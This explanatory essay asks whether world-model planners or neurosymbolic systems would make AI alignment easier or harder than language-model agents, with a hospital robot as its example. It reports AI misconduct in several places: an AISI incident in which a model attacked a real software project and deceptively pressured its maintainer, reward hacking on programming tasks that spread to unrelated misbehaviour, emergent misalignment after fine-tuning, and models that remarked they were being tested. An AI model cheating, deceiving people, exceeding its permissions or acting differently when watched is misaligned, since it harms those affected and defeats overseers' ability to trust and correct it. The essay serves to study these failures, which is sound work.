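# Would a shift to world-model or neurosymbolic architectures make AI alignment easier or harder?

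## Language models, world-model planners and neurosymbolic systems

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Most of this work now concerns language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict human-written text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Some researchers and companies expect other designs to replace them. One candidate is the world-model planner, which predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the action with the best predicted result. Another is the neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with components that follow explicit rules, such as logic solvers. Researchers disagree about whether such a change would make alignment easier or harder, and the answer may differ from one part of alignment to another.

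A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital illustrates the differences, because engineers could build it in any of the three ways. It carries drugs from the pharmacy in locked drawers, shares corridors and lifts with patients and staff, and opens the right drawer at the right bed.

### Training a language-model agent

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the network sees an enormous amount of human text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, a little at a time, to reduce this quantity:

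$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *x*ₜ is the token that came next, and *p* is the probability that the network with parameters θ gave to it. The formula has no term for truth or helpfulness. But predicting the next line of a nurse's handover note takes some knowledge of drugs, shifts and what worries nurses, so a network that learns to predict well also learns a lot about people. A system's natural-language prior is the set of concepts, habits and norms it starts with because of this stage.

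A pretrained network continues text, which is not the same as answering a request, so developers tune it on examples of instructions followed by good responses. They usually add reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The score comes from people who compare the model's answers, or from a second model that imitates their judgements.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a programming problem many times, software tests each attempt, and training makes the kind of attempt that passed more likely. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers and for longer tasks in which the model operates a browser or a command line. Before it answers or acts, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Typically only the final result is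 scored, so training strengthens habits of reasoning that tend to precede success, whether or not a person would approve of them.

Developers turn the trained model into an agent by running it in a loop, where it reads the situation, writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. A hospital robot built this way would receive "take the insulin to bed 12 before lunch" as text, along with camera images and a map, and would issue commands such as driving to a lift. The model can also control the motors more directly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes two robot models, RT-2 and OpenVLA, that start from networks pretrained on images and text. They then learn from demonstrations to produce movements as tokens, much as a language model produces words. Part of such a robot's goal is in the instruction and the rest is somewhere in its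 trained parameters, so no single component holds all of it.

### How a world-model planner chooses an action

In planning, a world model is a learned component that predicts how a situation will change under a given action. A planner built around one works in a cycle that engineers call model-predictive control. An encoder network turns the current observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a list of numbers representing the situation. The planner then proposes many candidate action sequences of a fixed length. For each sequence, the world model predicts the latent state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on to the end. A cost function scores each predicted step, where lower is better, and the planner adds up the scores for each sequence. It chooses the sequence with the lowest total, carries out only the first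 action, takes a new observation and starts again.

*VJEPA* (2026), a paper on world models that predict a range of possible futures, sets the cycle out as an algorithm. For the simpler case of a single predicted future, it comes to this:

$$\hat z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+k+1} = f(\hat z_{t+k},\, a_{t+k})$$

$$J(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(\hat z_{t+k+1},\, a_{t+k})$$

*E* is the encoder, *o* the observation, *z* the latent state (with a hat when it is the planner's estimate), *f* the world model, *a* an action, *c* the cost function and *H* the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner searches for the actions that minimize *J*.

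Suppose the hospital robot plans three steps ahead, using a cost function that increases with the remaining distance to the ward and with closeness to people. The main corridor gets costs of 2, 9 and 1, because the world model predicts a crowd at the second step. The route by the service lift gets 3, 3 and 3. The corridor's total is 12 and the lift route's is 9, so the robot sets off towards the lift. If the lift turns out to be broken, the robot detects this at its next observation and replans from there. Replanning also limits the harm from bad predictions, because errors build up along a predicted path and the robot carries out only the first step of each plan.

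Planners like this already control real robots, though modest ones. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta system whose encoder learned from 22 million videos and images. Zhu points out that a model trained only on video predicts what usually comes next, averaged over whatever the people on screen did, while a planner must predict what will follow from its own choice. The developers therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. The data included no rewards or labels for success or failure.

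An operator gives the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The planner scores each plan by the distance between that state and the one the model predicts for the end of the plan. It draws random action sequences, keeps the few with the smallest distances, draws new ones near those, and repeats. The developers ran the system on arms in two laboratories for reaching, grasping and moving objects, with no further training.

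*V-JEPA 2* departs from the general formula by scoring only the last predicted state. A plan in which the arm jolts a glass but leaves it standing therefore scores the same as one in which the arm avoids it. *Stuck in Place* (2026), a study of why planners of this kind stall, instead uses a weighted sum over the whole path. Even there, the default weights put about 51% of the total on the final predicted frame and only about 3% on the frame that the robot's next movement will reach. Settings like these are part of the robot's objective, but a person looking at the goal photograph would not see them.

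### Other uses and other kinds of world model

A developer can also use a world model during training and leave it out of the finished product. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning with a world model from learning in imagination, in which the model generates imagined experience and reinforcement learning uses it to train a policy, a network that maps situations directly to actions. PlaNet, an early system, planned at run time in a learned latent space, while its successor Dreamer trained a policy on imagined paths. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy may never use the world model after deployment, yet can keep the biases it learned in imagination. This makes a large difference for supervision, because engineers can record the candidate futures and scores a planner produces, but a policy trained in imagination need not produce either.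 World models can also serve as test beds, simulating how some other system would behave.

World models also differ in what they predict, and Wang and colleagues sort them into overlapping families. Latent models, such as those in PlaNet and Dreamer, predict the next latent state and usually the reward. They are fast because the state is compact, but it is hard to tell which physical facts the state retains.

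Value-only models discard more information. DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi without access to their rules, predicts rewards, promising moves and how well things will probably go from a given position, but it never reconstructs the board. This is efficient, but the model may retain no information about facts that don't affect the score. If engineers trained a hospital robot this way on delivery times alone, its model might contain no information about whether the patient ahead is unsteady on their feet.

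Video-generating models predict the images themselves. Genie, for example, learned from unlabelled video to produce environments that respond to a user's actions. It helps that people can watch these predictions, but a convincing picture can still get the physics wrong. Object-based models track objects and their positions. OccWorld, built for self-driving cars, predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. Such a model makes it easier to state a rule like "stay a metre away from people", provided it detects the people.

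### Neurosymbolic systems

A symbolic module, such as a logic solver, a proof checker or an ordinary computer program, works on explicit symbols by stated rules. A neurosymbolic system combines such modules with neural networks. Often the network handles messy input or suggests promising steps, and the symbolic module does the part that has to be exact. In the hospital, neural networks would read labels, recognise doors and people, and turn what they find into statements such as "drawer 2 contains insulin" and "patient 12 has a prescription for insulin". A symbolic planner would then look for a sequence of steps that completes the delivery without breaking any rule, such as the rule that a drawer stays locked until the robot has scanned a wristband that matches the prescription. A pharmacist could read the rule and the plan, but couldn't tell from them whether the networks had identified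 the drawer's contents and the patient correctly.

### Where the designs overlap

The three designs overlap. Language models plausibly contain a kind of world model. Zhu observes that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so predicting the next token can teach several skills, depending on what comes first in the sentence. For example, a model that continues "she pressed the button and" with "the lift doors opened" is predicting the result of an action. If the text instead begins with a person who wants to reach the fourth floor, and the model continues with her pressing the button, it is predicting the action, as a policy does. A world-model planner differs in that a separate component makes its predictions, and a search procedure uses them before every move.

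Even that boundary is becoming less clear. *LeWAM* (2026) presents a single network that jointly learns to predict consequences and propose actions. The network can act directly, or it can plan by using its predictions to refine its proposed actions. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) combines a learned latent world model with symbolic abstractions in a robot that plans over long tasks. Language-model agents routinely write and run programs, call logic solvers and submit mathematical arguments to proof checkers. By the definition above, a language model with a proof checker is already a neurosymbolic system.

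The label on a system is a poor guide to how hard it will be to align. It helps more to know which component makes the final choice of action, where the objective is, and how much of the system's knowledge came from human text. A hospital robot could use a language model to interpret a nurse's request and a world-model planner to steer through the corridor. It would have the strengths and faults of a language model when interpreting requests, and those of a world-model planner when steering.

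### Who is betting on a shift

AMI Labs is the most prominent bet on planners. Its co-founder Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years and decided to leave in November 2025. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that LeCun considers language models useful but not a route to real intelligence, and that he argues small children learn more about the world just by looking around than any chatbot can learn from the internet's text. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's funding at $1.03 billion.

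AMI Labs describes on its website world models that ignore the unpredictable details of sensor data, make predictions in a latent space and plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". It names industrial control, robotics and healthcare among its markets, and lists controllability and safety among its aims. The design is similar to the planning cycle above, and the safety argument depends largely on what is in the cost function and the guardrails.

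AMI Labs had little to show customers by late 2026. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference panel that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports that on October 29 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which a small model with the right data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. But a model can have a good picture of the world without acting competently, and according to Tech Times, preprints that LeCun's circle released in May had shown that current models of this type remain brittle.

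World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, introduced its Atlas model on September 1 in *Atlas* (2026). The model generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, and it accepts text, images, video and 3D data as input. It became generally available on November 12, according to the World Labs site. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy the company for $8.2 billion in shares and expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. Atlas is mainly a tool for making and simulating scenes, so it could help to train a hospital robot, or serve as one part of it, without ever deciding where the robot should go.

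The same caution applies to much of the funding. According to the newsletter The Deep View, Runway and Luma, which both work on video, raised $315 million and $900 million, and General Intuition, which focuses on reasoning about space and time, raised $320 million. Olson (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within two weeks in April 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026) describes billions of dollars and a growing share of top talent going into the field. These companies want models of the physical world for robots, cars, games and film, and many of them could succeed without replacing any language-model agents. Fortune (2026) found the near-term uses of world models less obvious than those of AI coding tools. Nothing that AMI Labs or World Labs had released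 by the start of December competes with a language-model agent at programming or office work.

### Three alignment problems and a fair comparison

Alignment covers several problems, and a change of design could help with one while making another worse. The first is specification, which means stating the system's goal in words, code or examples so that a system that does well on the stated goal also does what people wanted. Mathematical accounts of planning tend to assume this step is done. Zhu assumes a reward function (a cost function with the sign reversed) and notes in a footnote that designing one is an important engineering problem in itself. A specification for the hospital robot that rewards fast deliveries but doesn't mention sleeping patients is a bad one, however well the robot plans.

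Interpretability is the problem of understanding how a system works internally. An engineer might want to know whether a hospital robot represents the difference between a patient and a visitor, or whether it opened a drawer because of the prescription or because drawers at that bed usually open at noon. Oversight is the problem of supervising what the system does, which includes testing it before use, noticing when it is about to go wrong, and stopping or correcting it. The two support each other, but one is possible without the other. A nurse can halt a robot without understanding it, and a researcher may fully understand a network but too late to prevent its mistake.

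Any comparison between designs should hold capability equal. In a reaching test, the robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* could bring its gripper at most about 13 centimetres closer to its target with each action. It is safer than an agent with access to a company's servers because it can do so little, not because of its architecture. The useful comparison is between a planner and a language model that can both run the hospital's deliveries, with the same success rate and the same access to drugs.

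The language model in the comparison should also be a current one. The chatbots of 2023 owed most of their behaviour to human text and human ratings, and many familiar arguments for and against language models are still based on those chatbots. The agents of 2026 have gone through heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards them for results. A planner that minimises a cost function looks like a new kind of hazard when compared with a 2023 chatbot, but less so when compared with a 2026 agent, which has also learned to do whatever raises a score. How much of the natural-language prior survives such training is therefore one of the main open questions.

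Comparing these architectures at equal capability requires extrapolation, because nobody has yet built a world-model planner with the general ability of a language-model agent. The evidence about planners comes from robot arms, board games and simulated worlds. It is more useful for understanding how a mechanism fails than for estimating how often a far more capable system would fail.

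## What a system gains from learning on human text

Pretraining on human text gives a language model several things that discussions of the natural-language prior often conflate. The model learns what people value, for example that patients hate being woken at night. It also tends to behave as people do, so its default response to a sleeping patient resembles a nurse's. Finally, pretraining lets developers state goals in words, so writing "don't wake anyone" changes what the model does.

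A system can have one of these without the others. A con artist knows a lot about what people value and uses that knowledge to exploit them. Changing the architecture would remove some parts of the prior and leave others.

### What a planner would lose and what it could relearn

A language model acts by producing the continuation it predicts, while a planner uses its predictions only to compare possible actions. If a language model learns from a million written scenes in which nurses lower their voices at night, quiet speech becomes more likely in its own output. A planner's world model trained on a million videos of the same behavior gets better at predicting what nurses do, but the planner's objective doesn't change. A hospital robot controlled by that planner is no quieter unless the objective penalizes noise.

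A planner trained on video or by trial and error could learn much of what a language model learns from text. Video shows people stepping aside for a trolley, and experience would teach a hospital robot that patients it wakes tend to ring for a nurse. Other facts are harder to learn this way, since a video of someone signing a consent form doesn't show why consent matters. But developers could also train the world model on text. The planner would then know roughly what a language model knows, but as facts about people that are equally useful for comforting them and manipulating them.

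More data of this kind would not restore the tendency to behave as people do. Developers could partly restore it by training the planner to propose actions that people have demonstrated, but a search that is free to depart from those proposals will do so wherever another action is predicted to better meet its objective.

People would also be unable to give the planner goals directly in words. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* takes its goal from a photograph, which is a hard way to convey an instruction like "don't wake anyone". A language model could translate requests into goals for the planner, but the result would then depend on how well the translated goal matches the request.

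### The case for goals stated in words

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this channel makes language agents much safer than the alternatives. Language agents, in their sense, run on a language model and store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant had a written backstory and a running record of observations, which the model used to write a plan for the day. One of them, Sam Moore, decided to run in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

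Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first consider the problem of specifying a goal. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red brick over. A language agent would receive the instruction "put the red brick on the blue one", which a good language model would not interpret as flipping the brick.

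They make a similar point about agents that learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When it was moved to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys. An agent whose goal is written in words can work out that spare keys are useless. People can also read the agent's goals and plans in its file, which makes a dangerous plan easier to catch.

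They then put numbers on the benefit, starting from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that people lose control of human-level AI with catastrophic results. Carlsmith multiplies four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third by a factor of ten and halve the second:

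$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05\%$$

With milder cuts they get 1.9%. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 40 entirely because of the size of the assumed cuts, so the numbers illustrate their view but don't add evidence for it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss the objection that the underlying language model might have goals of its own. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs are driving an agent, and that it could carry a long-term plan forward only by writing it in a file that people can read. That was a fair description of many agents in 2023. Developers now train models as agents on long tasks, which gives a model many chances to learn how its outputs affect the result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also predicted that investment would move to reinforcement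 learning if language agents performed worse. Instead, developers applied reinforcement learning to the language agents themselves.

This weakens the claim that words bypass the problem of choosing a reward. A developer can tell a model to fix a program, but if training rewards it for passing the tests, it may learn to pass them by any means. One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples shows that a model can understand a goal without adopting it. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, explained how to steal without getting caught, although its developers had trained it to give helpful answers to harmless questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is strongest as a comparison with a planner, which has no built-in way to take "fix the program" as a goal.

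### Byrnes's argument from imitation and search

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more concerned with the tendency to behave as people do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that this tendency is the main reason current language models are fairly benign, and that other designs would lack it. The argument runs as follows:

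1. Actions chosen at random almost never accomplish anything difficult, so a system's competence needs an explanation.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the system imitates people, who would do something similar in its place, or it searches for whatever actions achieve a goal.
3. Imitation brings human norms along, because those norms shaped the behaviour that the system copies.
4. Search doesn't bring them along. It selects actions by their results, and facts about people enter only as means or obstacles.
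5. A system that gets its competence from search, without imitation, is therefore ruthless by default. It will lie or do harm whenever that serves its goal, unless its designers find a way to make it care about people, and nobody yet knows how.

The fourth step rests on the distinction between "is" and "ought", which Byrnes illustrates with a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed is in the queue, that he gets ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These are all "is" facts, and they give the observer a reason to join only if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people also react socially, perhaps by pitying Ahmed or wanting to fit in, so for them a little "ought" comes with the observation. Byrnes thinks this reaction is a peculiarity of human brains and that a learning system would not have it unless someone built it in. Understanding other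 minds wouldn't supply it either, since hunters can model their prey's thoughts very well.

According to Byrnes, language models avoid this because pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When a particular letter comes next in the training text, training makes the network more likely to output that letter. In human brains, predicting what someone will say and moving one's own mouth are separate operations, and people imitate others only when they are motivated to.

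Byrnes is mainly worried about future AI that learns as brains do, which he considers closer to MuZero than to a language model. But he counts planning algorithms that use a model of the world among the methods that make AI ruthless, so his argument covers world-model planners too. He is happy for systems that search ruthlessly to play chess or design chips. The danger comes when the search covers actions that affect people and the goal leaves out something they care about, which is a problem with how the cost function is written.

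The weakest step in the argument is the division into two explanations. Readers who commented on the 2026 post pointed out that a system can combine them. A model that first imitates people and then learns to pursue goals might pursue them within the moral limits that a decent scientist or entrepreneur respects. One commenter added that people also learn from observations that surprise them, which looks like neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Even if all competence comes from imitation or goal-directed search, ruthlessness follows only for a system that relies on search alone. A planner trained only on video and a cost function fits that description, but current language models combine the two.

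### Whether imitation still explains what language models can do

Byrnes estimated in 2025 that imitation explained about 99% of the competent behaviour of language models, and illustrated the estimate with made-up numbers. An untrained network might produce a difficult proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with a probability of 0.1%, and a fully trained one with a probability of 30%. One way to divide the credit is to count each doubling of the probability as one bit:

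$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8$$

On these numbers, pretraining gets about 95% of the credit. It would get most of the credit almost regardless of what came later, because an untrained network can't form a sentence. But if later training raised a model's rate of cheating from 1% to 90%, that would add fewer than seven bits, and they would matter more for alignment than most of the bits before them.

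Today's heavy use of reinforcement learning is also fairly recent. Between 2018 and 2023, developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, which grew by a factor of about a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Byrnes acknowledged in 2025 that his estimate might no longer hold if reinforcement learning grew enough.

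The mathematical results of 2026 give more reason to doubt the estimate. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*, and many other results assumed it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, in 14 million tokens of output and with no human input. The result has been formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

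The model can't have copied the algorithm from human text, because no human had found it. A system that only reproduced what experts would write might well have kept treating the hypothesis as a safe assumption. Anthropic's account of another 2026 result, a new bound related to the Riemann zeta function, gives some idea of how such discoveries happen, and the process looks much more like searching for whatever works than like reciting. A Claude model tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. After a staff member who was not a mathematician urged it on, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work.

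Imitation still supplied most of the materials. The 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects as different as counting algorithms and octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The copies also reviewed each other's work, which is a human practice. Most plausibly, imitation provided the concepts and habits of reasoning, while trial, checking and selection produced a combination that nobody had written down.

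Byrnes proposes a stricter test than solving an open problem. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have built new sciences on top of new sciences, as humans did without outside help. He predicts that language models as we know them would fail. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he also wrote that they would never reach superintelligence, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an important discovery that can elude people for a long time. AI helped prove that hypothesis in November 2026. The proof doesn't show what would happen in the box, but results like this make it harder to argue that AI must stay close to what people have already worked out.

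If imitation explains these results, it can produce much more ability than Byrnes expected, and developers who replaced it with a planner would lose human norms for a smaller gain in ability. If search explains them, his warning already applies to language models, and moving to a planner would be a smaller change. Byrnes accepts this second possibility, arguing that language models will either remain imitators until another design overtakes them or rely so heavily on search that they become ruthless too.

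The mathematics provides little evidence about the ruthlessness, because a relentless search for a proof harms nobody and a proof checker is hard to cheat. Researchers have had to study how models behave towards people to find out whether models learn human norms through imitation and keep them after later training.

### Whether human norms come along with imitation

The authors and characters in human text include murderers and swindlers as well as nurses, and a model trained on that text learns to imitate them all. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a little further training can be enough to bring out the harmful ones. They fine-tuned (further trained) an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

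*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The first figure is a poor guide to how often such a model misbehaves overall. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

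In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the cause. One explanation is that the examples serve, during training, as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. Someone who secretly adds flaws to a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, while a teacher who does it on request probably isn't. The 2026 follow-up found that misalignment from fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects depends on a shared internal pattern that exists in the model before any fine-tuning.

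Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such patterns back to the web. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with 5,400 examples for each subject. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice. They then used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular theme. When they strengthened a single feature associated with "evil" AI characters in a well-behaved model, 62% of its answers became misaligned. Weakening such a feature in a misaligned model could reduce its share of misaligned answers to about 1%.

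Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most strongly, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and the abuse of power. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had generated from the same material did. They don't yet know whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. If the format does, the result fits the split between knowledge and behaviour, because a model would learn what villains are like from reading stories about them, but would learn to behave like one from practice at answering as a villain.

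In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

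| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and the effect extended to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. It also persisted after all the models had gone through the same instruction and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The added documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

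The study measured which of two described actions a small model selects, and an agent may behave differently during a long task. The later training also included no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the kind of training most likely to erode the effect. Still, the study is good evidence that developers can adjust the tendencies a language model inherits from text by changing the text it is trained on.

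Neither kind of text would change the conduct of a planner with a hand-written cost function. Documents about well-behaved AI would only teach its world model some facts, so developers would lose an easy way to improve its conduct. Insecure code and stories about villains would not make its conduct worse, because emergent misalignment requires a system in which learning about a character can lead to acting like it. In this respect, the planner would be easier to align.

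### Whether those norms survive training for results

Byrnes expects the norms a model learns from text to weaken as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. In his account, some of a pretrained model's good behaviour would persist when circumstances changed, and some would last only until the model could gain from betrayal. Training on human ratings can't separate the two because they look the same to the rater. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which increases the share of behaviour of the second kind. Byrnes only sketches this mechanism and gives no measurements for it.

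In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic report that a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and that its misbehaviour then spread to situations unrelated to programming. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) notes a common objection from other researchers to this line of work, that fine-tuning a model on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. The objection applies less to the Anthropic result, because developers encounter cheating during reinforcement learning in their ordinary work.

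A model can know human values and still act against them. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. During the test, the model had internet access and some of its safeguards were off. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

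This is the gap between "is" and "ought" that Byrnes describes, here in a system pretrained on human text. The incident doesn't show that the prior has gone, since one case under unusual conditions is weak evidence about ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

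Byrnes and his commenters disagree most about whether developers can keep the norms in place. One commenter suggested that developers continue to train a model's character alongside its skills, so that good conduct never becomes a negligible part of what it learns, and put the chance of this working at more than 50%. Byrnes replied that a system that keeps discovering new things needs some measure of success to tell good ideas from bad, and that with enough learning this measure will outweigh everything the system took from people. No experiment has run long enough to settle the disagreement. Developers of a planner would face a harder problem, because more training on human examples would change only what the planner predicts or proposes. They would need to put any character they wanted it to have into the cost function.

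## Objectives written as cost functions

Having to write an objective down can also be an advantage. A planner's cost function is a separate component that engineers can read, test and change, whereas nobody can point to where a language model's goals are. This is the core of Yann LeCun's safety case. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and said that language models rely on fine-tuning instead.

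### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a planner that runs the same cycle of prediction, scoring and replanning as the hospital robot. Its cost module gives each predicted state *s* a score with two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The first part, the intrinsic cost, consists of terms that engineers hard-wire and learning can't alter. LeCun insists on this to prevent the system from drifting towards bad behaviour. He suggests terms for physical damage, dangerous heat and low battery, along with drives such as curiosity. Social terms would make the system find people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

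The second part is the critic, a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to beyond the steps the planner can practically simulate. During training, it receives a state from memory, predicts the intrinsic cost that the system recorded later, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. A hospital robot's critic might learn that entering the kitchen corridor just before noon usually leads to a crowd ten minutes later. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights *u* and *v* to suit the task.

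In a later lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun separated the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms that ensure safety. The planner adds the guardrail costs at every predicted step, so a good outcome can't offset danger along the way. For long tasks, he proposed several layers of planning with guardrails at each. The planner could also prepare for the worst of several predicted futures instead of the average. He concluded that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

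### What engineers gain from a separate objective

If nurses complain that the hospital robot passes too close to beds, an engineer can raise the weight on the penalty for doing so, and the next plan will reflect the change without any retraining. Before making the change, the engineer can run the old and new cost functions on thousands of recorded situations and compare the resulting choices. Afterwards, the engineer can check a log to see how much each term contributed to any decision. Developers can change a language model's instructions just as quickly, but they can't look up how much weight an instruction carries relative to the habits the model learned in training.

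*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), by Steven Byrnes, is a detailed critique of the design, but Byrnes accepts part of this case. In the comments below the post, he wrote that having the world model and the critic as separate data structures in known places gives engineers more interventions to consider, even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers. Another commenter warned against trusting these labels, because a critic may also learn to do some predicting and planning.

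LeCun also argues that language models are uncontrollable in principle. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. But a Claude model produced 14 million tokens before it reached the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the chance of writing that much without a mistake is less than one in a million, so the model must have recovered from errors. The case for planners therefore has to rest on the merits of the cost function.

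LeCun's own design weakens the claim that it is safe by construction. The hard-wired terms can't change, but the configurator sets their weights, and a weight near zero on human pain would disable that term without altering it. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and doesn't specify how it would work. Engineers could fix the guardrail weights permanently, but the same weights would then have to suit both routine situations and emergencies.

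The other feature is a fast mode of acting. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes training a policy network to copy the planner's choices. When the system acts through that policy, no guardrail checks the action beforehand.

### Byrnes's reply

LeCun writes that the engineer "merely" has to design an objective, which he says is much simpler than programming a behaviour. Byrnes thinks that almost all of the difficulty lies in designing the objective, and that LeCun covers it in a few sentence fragments.

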